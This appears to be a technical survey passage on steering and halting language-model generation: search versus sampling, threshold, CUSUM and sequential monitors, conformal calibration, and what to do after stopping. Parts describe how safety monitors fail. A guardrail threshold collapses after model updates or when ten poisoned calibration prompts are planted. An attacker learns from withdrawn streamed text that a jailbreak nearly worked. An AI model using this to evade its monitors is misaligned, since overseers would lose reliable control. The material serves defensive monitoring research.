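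The case for sampling is stronger when the scorer is imperfect. A search for the highest score favours the prefixes that the scorer overrates most, which is one cause of over-optimisation. For this reason, *Rollout Roulette* (2025) proposes particle filtering as a more robust alternative to search. In one comparison in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search performed over 20% better than plain repeated sampling when each used one sample, but about 5% worse when each used 32. The disadvantage was greater on harder problems.

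*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that particle filtering can itself become almost a greedy search. Suppose four partial answers have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first has a 75% chance of filling each of the four places in the next round, so it fills all four nearly a third of the time. If the scorer overrated it, any better answers are then lost. The paper proposes a variant that keeps the answers varied for longer and looks ahead before choosing.

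Searching is easiest to justify when any correct answer will do and a program can recognise one. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) prove that the strategy that reaches a target in the fewest steps on average never needs to undo more than the latest step. It keeps one prefix, samples an extension, and accepts it only if that lowers the expected number of remaining steps. Otherwise it discards the extension and samples another. If each of 20 steps has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, this takes 40 sampled extensions on average, whereas a single uninterrupted run succeeds about once in a million. VGB with perfect scores would need about 400 moves, because it keeps deleting good steps.

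The proof assumes that the expected number of remaining steps is known exactly. Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that small relative errors can make any method exponentially slow if an adversary chooses them. Their practical version therefore works much like sampling: it returns to a randomly chosen earlier prefix, strongly favouring the most promising ones. With GPT-4 on 100 hard puzzles that involve combining four given numbers to make 24, it solved 81% with two runs per puzzle. Tree-of-Thoughts, which expands several partial solutions level by level, solved 74% with one run per puzzle but still used about a quarter more tokens.

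Searching is the better default for a puzzle or a program with reliable tests. Sampling suits tasks that need varied answers, and it is safer when the only check on the result is an imperfect scorer.

### When the reader has already seen the deleted text

VGB's guarantees cover only the text at the end of the walk. In the bracket test, VGB took an average of 393 moves to produce a 17-token text, and about 188 of those moves were deletions. If the output is streamed, the reader sees the deleted text too. For example, VGB might write that Lena Maas was born in 1998, then delete the year and write "born in Rotterdam" instead, but the reader may still remember the year.

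The system can hold back the whole answer until the walk ends, but this causes a long delay. It can also run a separate walk for each sentence and display the sentence when that walk finishes. The reader still sees no deletions, but VGB can't repair a sentence after displaying it, so errors can build up again from one sentence to the next. They should build up more slowly than with token-by-token steering. An answer of 400 tokens might have 20 sentences, and if a sentence choice is about as inaccurate as a token choice, the square-root rule gives a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20.

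## Setting the point at which to interrupt

A steered model can still produce a prefix that isn't worth continuing, so a builder may also want a rule for when to halt. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study the simplest such rule, which halts the system at the first step $t$ whose score $s_t$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$ that the builder picks.

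Suppose the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the steps of a mathematical solution would score 0.92, 0.85, 0.31 and 0.78. The system halts after the third step, so the base model never writes the fourth, in which it might have corrected itself. If the estimator gives high scores to suspicious text, as a hallucination probe does, the system instead halts at the first score above the threshold.

The rule makes an error if it interrupts an output that would have turned out well or lets a bad output run to the end. Its false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it interrupts, and its power is the share of bad outputs that it interrupts. Raising $\lambda$ increases both.

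### False alarms over many checks

A builder might collect scores from good outputs and choose the threshold that only 1% of those scores fall below. This fails on a stream, because every output gets many scores and a single low one stops it. If an output has 100 checks and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

To interrupt only 5% of good outputs, each check would need a false alarm chance of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

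In practice, checks are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes are almost the same text and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Gao points out that if the dependence is unknown, the rate for a whole output can be anywhere from the rate for one check to that rate multiplied by the number of checks. For 100 checks at 1%, the range is 1% to 100%, and collecting more single scores does not narrow it.

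The same calculation applies to a task that consists of several outputs. If an AI agent has ten independent chances of a false alarm during one task, at 5% each, it will be interrupted in about 40% of the tasks it would have done properly. The builder therefore has to decide whether the limit on false alarms applies to each message or to the whole task.

Published false alarm rates also need a unit, such as per token or per text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compares detectors at a false alarm rate of 1% per correct token. The texts have about 120 tokens, so if alarms were independent, a detector would interrupt about 70% of the texts without errors. Itkin notes that a limit of 1% per text would require a rate near 0.01% per token.

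### Moving averages and running totals

A single threshold reacts to the worst score in an output, so a noisy estimator triggers it often. A moving average reduces the noise. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a monitor for long conversations that averages the last 20 scores and can't raise an alarm until it has 20. If one score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest stay at 0.9, the average falls only to 0.86. Averaging prevents a false alarm from one stray score, but it would also hide an invented two-token birth year. A long window is therefore better suited to tone, which usually changes over several sentences, than to facts.

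CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule from industrial quality control that adds up evidence of a fault:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t), \qquad e_t = \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{invented})}{P(x_t \mid \text{sound})}$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measurements at token $t$, and the evidence $e_t$ is positive when they are more typical of invented text than of sound text. The total never falls below zero, so a long sound opening does not delay the response to later errors. Suppose each sound token lowers the total by 0.5, each invented token raises it by 1, and the system halts at 3. Starting from 0, a single invented token raises the total to 1, and two sound tokens bring it back to 0. Three invented tokens in a row raise it to 3, and the system halts.

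If the builder knows both probabilities and false alarms have to be rare, no rule can react much faster than CUSUM. Itkin estimates that an invented token supplies 3.5 units of evidence on average. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a detector needs $\ln 100$, or 4.6 units, so the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens. Real detectors were much slower when Itkin tested them on 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection with invented passages marked by annotators. The next table gives the results at one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

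| Detector | Errors caught | Average delay for those caught, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, single threshold | 31% | 30.8 |
| Nonlinear classifier, single threshold | 40% | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network, single threshold | 30% | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 |

A better score for each token accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in delay from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens, while adding up the evidence accounted for only about 4.5 tokens. The fastest detector also caught the fewest errors, and delay was measured only on the errors each detector caught, so the comparison probably makes it look faster than it is. Invented passages averaged 11 tokens, so even the fastest alarm tends to come after the passage is complete.

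### Testing the whole sequence of scores

CUSUM looks for the moment at which a text goes wrong. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, instead test whether the scores so far look more like those of outputs that end badly or of outputs that end well. Their statistic is

$$M_t = \frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{bad ending})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{good ending})}$$

The average of $M_t$ over good outputs stays at 1, however long the outputs are. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ on a good output is therefore at most $\alpha$. To keep the chance of halting a good output to at most 5%, the system halts when $M_t$ reaches 20. This limit covers all the checks together, so the builder does not have to know how many there will be.

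In practice nobody knows the two probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step to predict the chance $g$ of a good ending from the scores so far. If $\pi$ is the overall share of good outputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$M_t = \frac{1-g}{g}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are good. When $g$ has fallen to 0.4, $M_t$ is 13.5 and the model continues writing. When $g$ reaches 0.3, $M_t$ is 21 and the system stops the model. Errors in $g$ undermine the theoretical limit, so the team also has a version that sets the threshold using labelled outputs.

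### Calibrating on whole outputs

The builder can calibrate any of these rules by treating each output as one observation. With a single threshold, the system interrupts an output if its lowest score is below $\lambda$. The builder therefore lets a set of outputs run to the end, keeps the good ones, and records the lowest score of each. These lowest scores account for the number of checks and the dependence between them.

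Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold from such data with a guarantee. Given $n$ good outputs, it takes the strictest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ outputs that the threshold would stop and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on false alarms. If it would stop $k$ of them, the left side equals $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 199 good outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may stop at most 9, because $(9+1)/(199+1)$ is 5%. The builder sorts the 199 lowest scores and sets $\lambda$ equal to the tenth from the bottom.

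The extra 1 accounts for the next output. If a new good output comes from the same source as the other 199, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The system interrupts it only if it ranks among the bottom ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This false alarm rate holds even with a poor estimator, but the system then catches few bad outputs.

Most of the effort goes into labelling which outputs are good. Collecting 199 good outputs means labelling about 220 if the model is right 90% of the time, and about 765 if it is right 26% of the time.

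### A limit on average or with high probability

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have collected. A different set of 199 outputs would give a slightly different threshold, and the true false alarm rate at that threshold would typically be about 1.5 percentage points above or below 5%. The rate would exceed 5% for 46% of calibration sets. A service that calibrates once keeps the rate its calibration set gave it, even over millions of requests.

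A builder can ask for a stricter guarantee, with a 95% chance that the chosen threshold's true false alarm rate is at most 5%. The number of calibration outputs it stops must then be so low that a threshold with a true rate of 5% would stop that few or fewer at most 5% of the time. The table gives the largest number of stopped outputs allowed under each limit, calculated from the binomial distribution.

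| Good outputs collected | 5% limit on average | 5% limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No usable threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 199 | 9 | 4 |
| 999 | 49 | 38 |

With 199 outputs, the higher confidence halves the average false alarm rate to 2.5% but also reduces power somewhat. With 999 outputs, the average rate is 3.9%, so collecting more data recovers some of the lost power.

With fewer than 59 good outputs, even a threshold that stops none of them can't give 95% confidence. The method of Sadhuka and colleagues then sets an infinite threshold, so it never stops anything. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao warns against reporting the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

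The builder can limit missed errors instead of false alarms. To do this, the builder calibrates on the bad outputs and chooses the lowest threshold that lets through no more than the permitted share of them. That threshold determines the false alarm rate. For some estimators, no threshold satisfies both limits.

### Thresholds against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared calibrated thresholds with two versions of E-valuator on MATH, a set of math problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 26%. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored each step, and another model checked the final answers against the known solutions.

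All the monitors stayed within their false alarm limits except the version of E-valuator that uses the theoretical threshold of $1/\alpha$, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The version of E-valuator calibrated on labelled outputs had about the same power as a single threshold set with high confidence.

When the single thresholds caught a wrong answer, they did so about halfway through the solution on average, much earlier than either version of E-valuator. Sadhuka and colleagues had reported the opposite on six datasets, where E-valuator caught more failures than thresholds on the raw scores and stopped them sooner. The single thresholds may have been faster here because a process reward model bases each score on the whole solution so far, so one low score may already reflect most of the evidence. The averages also leave out missed errors, so a method that catches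 additional, less obvious errors late in a solution will look slower. They are measured from the start of the solution rather than from the first mistake, so they don't show how much faulty text a reader would see.

The choice of estimator mattered more than the choice of rule. For Mistral, the team replaced the process reward model with the lowest token log-probability in each step. With the false alarm limit near 30%, power was above 0.9 with the reward model and about 0.5 with log-probabilities. Out of 1,000 problems, Mistral solves about 260, and either monitor would interrupt up to 78 of those correct solutions. The reward model monitor would interrupt more than 660 of the 740 wrong solutions, and the log-probability monitor would interrupt about 370.

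Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right, as with halting on SimpleQA. Over 1,000 problems, a monitor on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same false alarm rate and a power of 0.9 would interrupt 270 correct solutions to catch 90 wrong ones.

In tests on harmful content, power also depended heavily on the estimator. It was close to 1 with the Streaming Content Monitor, which had been trained on similar data. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it stayed below 0.8 on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The calibrated version of E-valuator had the highest power in those conversations, so both kinds of rule are worth trying when there is enough labelled data.

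A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, so builders should compare estimators by the share of cases they catch at the intended false alarm limit. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor for low false alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of cases it caught at a 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt for a 5% limit made detection worse.

### When the limit no longer holds

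The guarantee holds only if the calibration outputs resemble the ones the system will monitor, so a change of topic can break it. In Gao's tests of AI agents, thresholds calibrated for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Gao calculates that if the new tasks had resembled the old ones, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

The limit on false alarms also applies to the average over topics, so some users can get far more false alarms than it allows. One of Gao's text-based monitors had a false alarm rate of 2.7% across all tasks but 14% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, although this difference comes from only two false alarms. Long outputs are also more likely to trigger a false alarm because they go through more checks.

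Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied a related rule that withholds finished answers with low scores in order to limit the error rate among the answers that readers see. With thresholds calibrated on one dataset and applied to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new material, which made the target very hard to reach. Even for a model that is wrong only 24% of the time, a perfect estimator would have to withhold a share $w$ of the answers, all of them wrong, such that

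$$\frac{0.24 - w}{1 - w} = 0.10$$

This gives $w \approx 15.6\%$, and a real estimator would have to withhold more. A limit on false alarms has no such minimum, because a system that never halts always meets it. On a new topic, a monitor can therefore stay within its limit while its power drops to zero, and the builder will notice only by also checking bad outputs.

Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold continually as the true answers became known, but still missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Kotte attributes this to receiving feedback only on the answers shown. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld answers, and withheld whatever it couldn't certify, met the target every time. Interruption leaves the same gap, because nobody learns how an interrupted output would have ended. A builder can fill this gap by letting a small random sample of interrupted outputs finish out of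 the reader's sight and then judging them.

A new version of the base model can also invalidate the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the base model. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that raises all scores equally keeps that order but pushes more scores past the threshold. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, did little harm to monitors, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The paper therefore recommends rechecking monitors after any change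 to the weights.

Shire and Kim restored the false alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which required no new labels. Resetting a monitor that scores outputs takes more work, because the new model writes new outputs and someone has to judge them. The stored set also has to be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. A 1% limit on false alarms allows ten alarms in 1,000 prompts, and the planted prompts accounted for all ten.

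Steering changes the prefixes that the monitor scores. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) state that their use of conformal risk control requires the model, the decoding rule and the score to be fixed before calibration. Suppose 5% of ordinary sentences score below the threshold, and the builder then starts using the same estimator to choose the best of five candidates. If the candidates are independent, all five fall below the threshold about three times in ten million, so the monitor almost never halts. The bad sentences that remain are the ones the estimator scores too high. The builder should calibrate on outputs written with the same steering settings, and preferably use a different estimator to decide when to halt.

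Recalibration can take only a few hundred labelled examples. Chen and Li used that many to adapt their system to a harder set of mathematics problems, and the share of problems it answered wrongly fell from 30.3% to 5.8%, below the target of 6.5%. Gao adds that a system also needs recalibrating when its response to an alarm changes, because that response affects how many more alarms a task can produce.

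### Classifiers in commercial use

Anthropic runs classifiers of this kind on its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Exstill* (2026), the output classifier scores each token as the reply streams and halts the reply when the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that pairs a probe with a stronger check for suspicious exchanges. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. To show with 95%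 confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 0.05%, or one in 2,000, a builder would need about 6,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

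## What to do after stopping

Stopping early leaves the reader with a fragment, so the system needs a next step. The right step depends on why it stopped. For example, a proof that has gone wrong needs a different response from a solution whose answer stopped changing long ago, or a biography with one doubtful date.

### When the attempt looks hopeless

A system can give up on an attempt and pass the question to a person or a stronger model, or admit that it has no answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, work out when this pays. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Abstaining earns a fixed reward $r_\perp$, which the builder sets according to how useful the fallback is. At every token the system estimates the value of the prefix, here the probability that the finished answer will be correct, and it stops as soon as

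$$V(x, y_{1:t}) < r_\perp$$

Suppose the fallback is an engineer who solves 90% of the problems and whose time costs half of what a correct answer is worth. The reward for abstaining is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Of 100 half-written solutions, 60 have a value of 0.8 and 40 have a value of 0.2. If the model finishes them all, 48 + 8 = 56 will be correct. Stopping the weak 40 gives up 8 correct answers but earns 40 × 0.4 = 16, so the total is 48 + 16 = 64.

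A wrong answer often does more harm than no answer, and the builder can account for this in $r_\perp$. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, "I don't know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth $-h$. Rescaling these so that a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right answer is worth 1 gives $r_\perp = h/(1+h)$. The system should then stop when the value is below 0.2 if $h$ is 0.25, below 0.5 if $h$ is 1, and below 0.75 if $h$ is 3.

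Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this rule never gives a lower average reward than letting every output finish. It can still stop too early, because it compares stopping now only with running to the end, not with writing a little more before deciding. Suppose stopping gives a reward of 0.4 and a solution has a value of 0.35, but the next step will show that the value is either 0.7 or 0, with equal chances. The rule stops, for a reward of 0.4. Waiting one step and then deciding gives 0.7 half the time and 0.4 the other half, or 0.55 on average. The proof that the rule beats a single check at a fixed token therefore needs a condition, such as that weak attempts never recover before that token.

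In the experiments, a small probe estimated at every token the chance that the model's answer would be correct. Other methods made one decision, either before the model wrote anything or after a fixed number of tokens. The table shows each method's accuracy on the olympiad problems it still answered when it abstained on 90% of them.

| Base model | Never abstaining | Best method before writing | Best method at a fixed token | Checking every token |
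|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would solve 160 unaided. With the stopping rule, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, so the rule loses 96 correct answers and avoids 804 wrong ones. Stopping is worthwhile if the fallback is worth more than 96/900, or about 0.11, of a correct answer. For Qwen, the rule loses 339 correct answers and avoids 561 wrong ones, so the fallback must be worth more than about 0.38 of a correct answer.

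Checking every token takes some computation, because the model has to write part of an answer before the system can reject it. When the methods abstained on 10% of questions, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding in advance. When they abstained on 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. On average, the rule stopped the model in the first half of the answer. A probe trained on school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems.

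Restarting is also a fallback. Its value is the chance that a new attempt succeeds, minus a penalty for the time and compute it uses. That chance is usually lower than the model's average success rate, because a failed attempt suggests that the problem is hard. Suppose a model solves half its problems 80% of the time and the other half 6% of the time, for an average of 43%. After one failure, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that a second attempt succeeds is only 19%.

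Restarting until the monitor lets an attempt finish is also risky. If the monitor interrupts 70% of bad attempts and 10% of good ones, 92% of the attempts that finish are correct on an easy problem, but only 16% are on a hard one. A builder should cap the number of restarts and have the system abstain if the last attempt is also interrupted.

### When the answer is already settled

A reasoning model's answer may settle long before the model finishes deliberating. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured this by cutting off the deliberation after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during deliberation in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

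These averages cover very different tasks. After the team smoothed out changes lasting only a few sentences, the answer never changed in 99% of tasks that required choosing a software tool, 67% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of problems with a numerical answer. On harder tests, including graduate-level science questions and the 2026 AIME problems, 32% to 67% of the deliberation still came after the last change of answer.

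A live system can't tell whether a change of answer is the last one, so Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's current answer would match its final one. The system stops the deliberation when the probe's score passes a threshold. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, this saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on the numerical problems lowered accuracy by about 4%.

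Some of the later tokens may be checks that found no error, although the paper's title implies that they only explain a decision already made. If one check in twenty corrects an answer, the other nineteen look redundant afterwards, but the model could not have predicted which one would be needed.

A settled answer can also be wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many integers have a square below 10, and the model counts only the positive ones. It will answer 3 after every sentence, although the correct answer is 7. The probe should give this answer a high score, because it learned to predict the model's own final answer. Finishing early does no harm here, since the model would have been wrong anyway, but the stability is no reason to trust the answer. A builder who also has an estimator of value can finish when a settled answer has a high value and abstain when it has a low one.

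Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a similar pair of predictions for models that search for documents several times before answering. They made the model answer after every search and measured how closely its words matched the correct answer. Most searches made no difference. A typical run had one search, often an early one, that substantially changed the answer's quality. Some searches made the answer worse.

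One system predicts how good the current answer is and how much the latest search improved it. If both predictions are high, it stops and gives that answer. If both are low but it rated an earlier answer highly, it goes back to the earliest such answer. Otherwise it keeps searching. For Search-R1, a system built on a model with 7 billion parameters, this method cut the average number of searches by 10.89%, from 3.21 to 2.86, and kept 97.60% of the answer quality. A different setting kept 98.49% with 0.06 more searches per question.

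The saving is modest, partly because there were only about three searches to begin with and partly because the predictions were weak. The best correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.438, so the predictions explained at most about a fifth of the variation in quality. Predicting the gain from a single search was harder, with a correlation of at most 0.321. Even so, the rule gave better answers than limiting every question to the same number of searches.

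### When many attempts run in parallel

For hard problems, a system may write hundreds of solutions and take the most common answer. It can save computation by dropping weak attempts before they finish, as in early rejection. Manvi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, proposed that the language model itself can predict, even partway through an answer, whether it could do better. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, instead use the next-token probabilities, so their method, DeepConf, needs no training. They define the confidence at token $i$ as

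$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ most probable tokens. When the model strongly favours one token, the others have tiny probabilities, which makes the average large. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give a confidence of 1.42, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08.

DeepConf averages confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by its lowest such average, so that one weak stretch counts even in a long solution. For each new problem, it first runs 16 attempts to the end and sets a threshold from their scores. The strict version sets the threshold so that only the top 10% of those attempts would have survived, and the lenient version keeps the top 90%. DeepConf then stops any later attempt as soon as its average falls below the threshold.

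The system then takes a vote over the finished attempts' answers, giving more weight to the confident attempts. It stops writing new attempts once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 attempts. The next table compares this method with an ordinary majority vote over 512 finished attempts on problems from two mathematics competitions.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Lenient DeepConf | Tokens saved | Strict DeepConf | Tokens saved |
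|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 41% | 86.4% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 19% | 64.5% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32% | 92.0% | 76% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and most of these differences in accuracy are too small to matter. The paper's abstract reports 99.9% accuracy and an 84.7% token saving, but they come from different experiments. The system reached 99.9% by selecting among 512 finished attempts, which saves no tokens. When it stopped attempts early, its accuracy on the same problems was 97.9%.

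The savings come from two rules: dropping attempts and stopping early when the answers agree. If the first 16 attempts all agree, the system stops there and saves about 97% of the tokens without dropping any. An ordinary vote that stops once the answers agree would therefore get part of the saving. Using 85% fewer tokens also doesn't make the answer arrive 85% sooner, because the reader has to wait for the slowest of the first 16 attempts.

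DeepConf can lower accuracy when a model is confident and wrong. In a test on finished attempts, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 fell from 92.9% to 88.9% when the vote included only the 10% of attempts that were most confident near the end. Fu and colleagues recommend the lenient setting for such cases, although it saves much less computation.

Later work tries to use information from all the attempts at once. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) argues that stopping rules designed for a single attempt work less well when attempts run in parallel, because they don't account for how the attempts develop relative to one another. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) first writes one solution greedily, looks for a good point to branch, and samples alternatives only from there, which avoids writing many separate openings. Across three benchmarks and three reasoning models, it performed about as well as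 ordinary parallel voting with 7% to 30% fewer tokens and 38% to 57% less running time.

Branching later often led to much better attempts than branching early. *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, by contrast, found it useful to generate more candidates at the start. The difference may be due to the tasks, since the opening of a reply largely determines whether it refuses a request, while the opening of a mathematical solution may only restate the problem.

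### When one passage is faulty

If most of a text is sound, the system can replace the faulty part and keep the rest. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) describes Streaming-VR, a method that does this sentence by sentence. A version of Mistral 7B trained for the task checks each new sentence, taking the earlier ones into account. If it finds an error, GPT-4o rewrites the sentence, and the text continues from the corrected version. The main argument for correcting a sentence before the model builds on it is that, in the paper's experiments, about 37.6% of answers contained errors that followed from an earlier error.

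GPT-4o made the checker's training data by rephrasing some sentences from reference answers and adding false information to others. Each false sentence came at the end of an otherwise correct passage, which should match the text the checker gets in use if every earlier error has been repaired.

The team compared Streaming-VR with a method that checks the finished answer and rewrites all of it if it contains an error. The table shows factual accuracy scores on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, for models with no documents to consult.

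| Writer | Without repair | Rewriting the whole answer | Rewriting sentences | Tokens rewritten, whole answer | Tokens rewritten, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 113.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 117.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 100.4 | 61.9 |

Repairing single sentences gave the same accuracy with about 40% fewer rewritten tokens. But repair made GPT-4o's answers worse. After repair, all three writers' answers scored almost the same, so the result seems to depend more on the repairer than on the original text. The repairer had no new information and relied on a much smaller model to identify the wrong sentences. When that model flags a correct sentence, GPT-4o may replace it with a worse one. Repair is therefore most promising when the repairer has more knowledge than the writer or can look things up.

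Ko and colleagues report that Streaming-VR is about 1.95 times as fast as rewriting whole answers, although they could not run the writer and the checker at the same time. They also assume that checking takes the same amount of computation for both methods, which is true only if the checker stores its earlier computations.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) repairs harmful text without a separate rewriter. The system treats a stretch of text as a complete claim when it is long enough and a full stop or line break becomes likely. A guardrail, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, then scores the text so far. If the text doesn't score as safe enough, the system deletes the latest claim and the base model writes another. If the new claims keep failing, the system slightly disturbs the base model's stored computations so that the next drafts differ more.

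In tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, this took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 when the guardrail kept its earlier computations. Writing ten complete replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds, and the chosen replies had a higher average risk.

Kang and colleagues also use test prompts to calculate an upper limit on the risk, which they measure with the guardrail's unsafety score. If the average risk over 200 prompts is 0.05, their formula gives a limit of just under 0.1 with 95% confidence. The limit therefore doesn't cover harmful text that the guardrail fails to recognise, and the same guardrail decides which claims to delete.

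Another of their theorems is that, if one unsafe claim always makes the whole reply unsafe, resampling gives exactly the distribution of the base model's safe replies. This looks too strong for a system that only goes back to the start of the latest claim. Suppose a reply is equally likely to open with a refusal or an agreement, and the guardrail accepts both openings. The next claim is always safe after a refusal but safe only one time in ten after an agreement. Then 91% of the base model's safe replies open with a refusal. If the system resamples only the second claim, 50% of its replies open with a refusal, because it never resamples the opening. VGB does not have this problem because it can delete further back.

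### What the reader waits for, loses and sees

The responses differ in how long they take, which good answers they lose and what appears on the screen.

| Response | Delay | Good answers lost | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Less than a full answer, plus any time the fallback takes | Every correct answer the monitor stops | A refusal, or an answer from elsewhere |
| Restart | Up to one more full answer per restart | Few, unless the system runs out of restarts | A complete answer, later |
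| Finish early | Less than usual | Those that further deliberation would have corrected | A complete answer, sooner |
| Drop weak attempts | At least the slowest of the first attempts | Those that only unconfident attempts found | One answer at the end |
| Repair a passage | A check for each passage and a new draft for each alarm | Correct passages that repair makes worse | Clean text, if the system shows each passage only after checking it |

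With early finishing and parallel attempts, the reader usually sees nothing until the system has decided what to show. Streamed text is harder to handle because a faulty passage may already be on the screen.

Holding back the latest sentence until it has been checked avoids most withdrawals and adds little delay. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, per second, and a person reads four words per second. A sentence of 25 tokens takes half a second to write, so the reader waits an extra half second for the first words, plus the time for the check. After ten seconds, the model has written about 370 words and the reader has read 40. By then, the system can check and even rewrite the next sentence before the reader reaches it. This lead disappears if the model is slow or most drafts fail. If nine in ten drafts of a claim are unsafe, the system must write and check ten drafts on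 average to get a safe one.

A short buffer doesn't help if the system finds an error several sentences later. If the system silently changes Lena Maas's birth year, someone who has already read the first version may never notice. Crossing out the old year and adding a short note makes the correction visible, but keeps the mistake on the page. The model can also write the correction into the next sentence, and training with a probe can encourage it to do this.

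Withdrawing dangerous instructions after showing them is too late, because the user may have copied the text, and a program that receives the stream has already stored every token. An attacker who sees text disappear midway also learns that the last attempt nearly worked. If a few lines could do serious harm, the system should hold back the whole reply until the last check is complete, at least for requests that already look suspicious.

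## How selecting by a score can lower true quality

A system that picks the highest-scoring candidate relies on higher scores going with better text. That can hold for nearly all outputs and still fail for the ones the system picks, because an output can get the top score by being good or by being badly overrated. This failure can occur without any training, because each extra candidate gives the estimator another chance to badly overrate an output, which the system then picks.

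### A worked example

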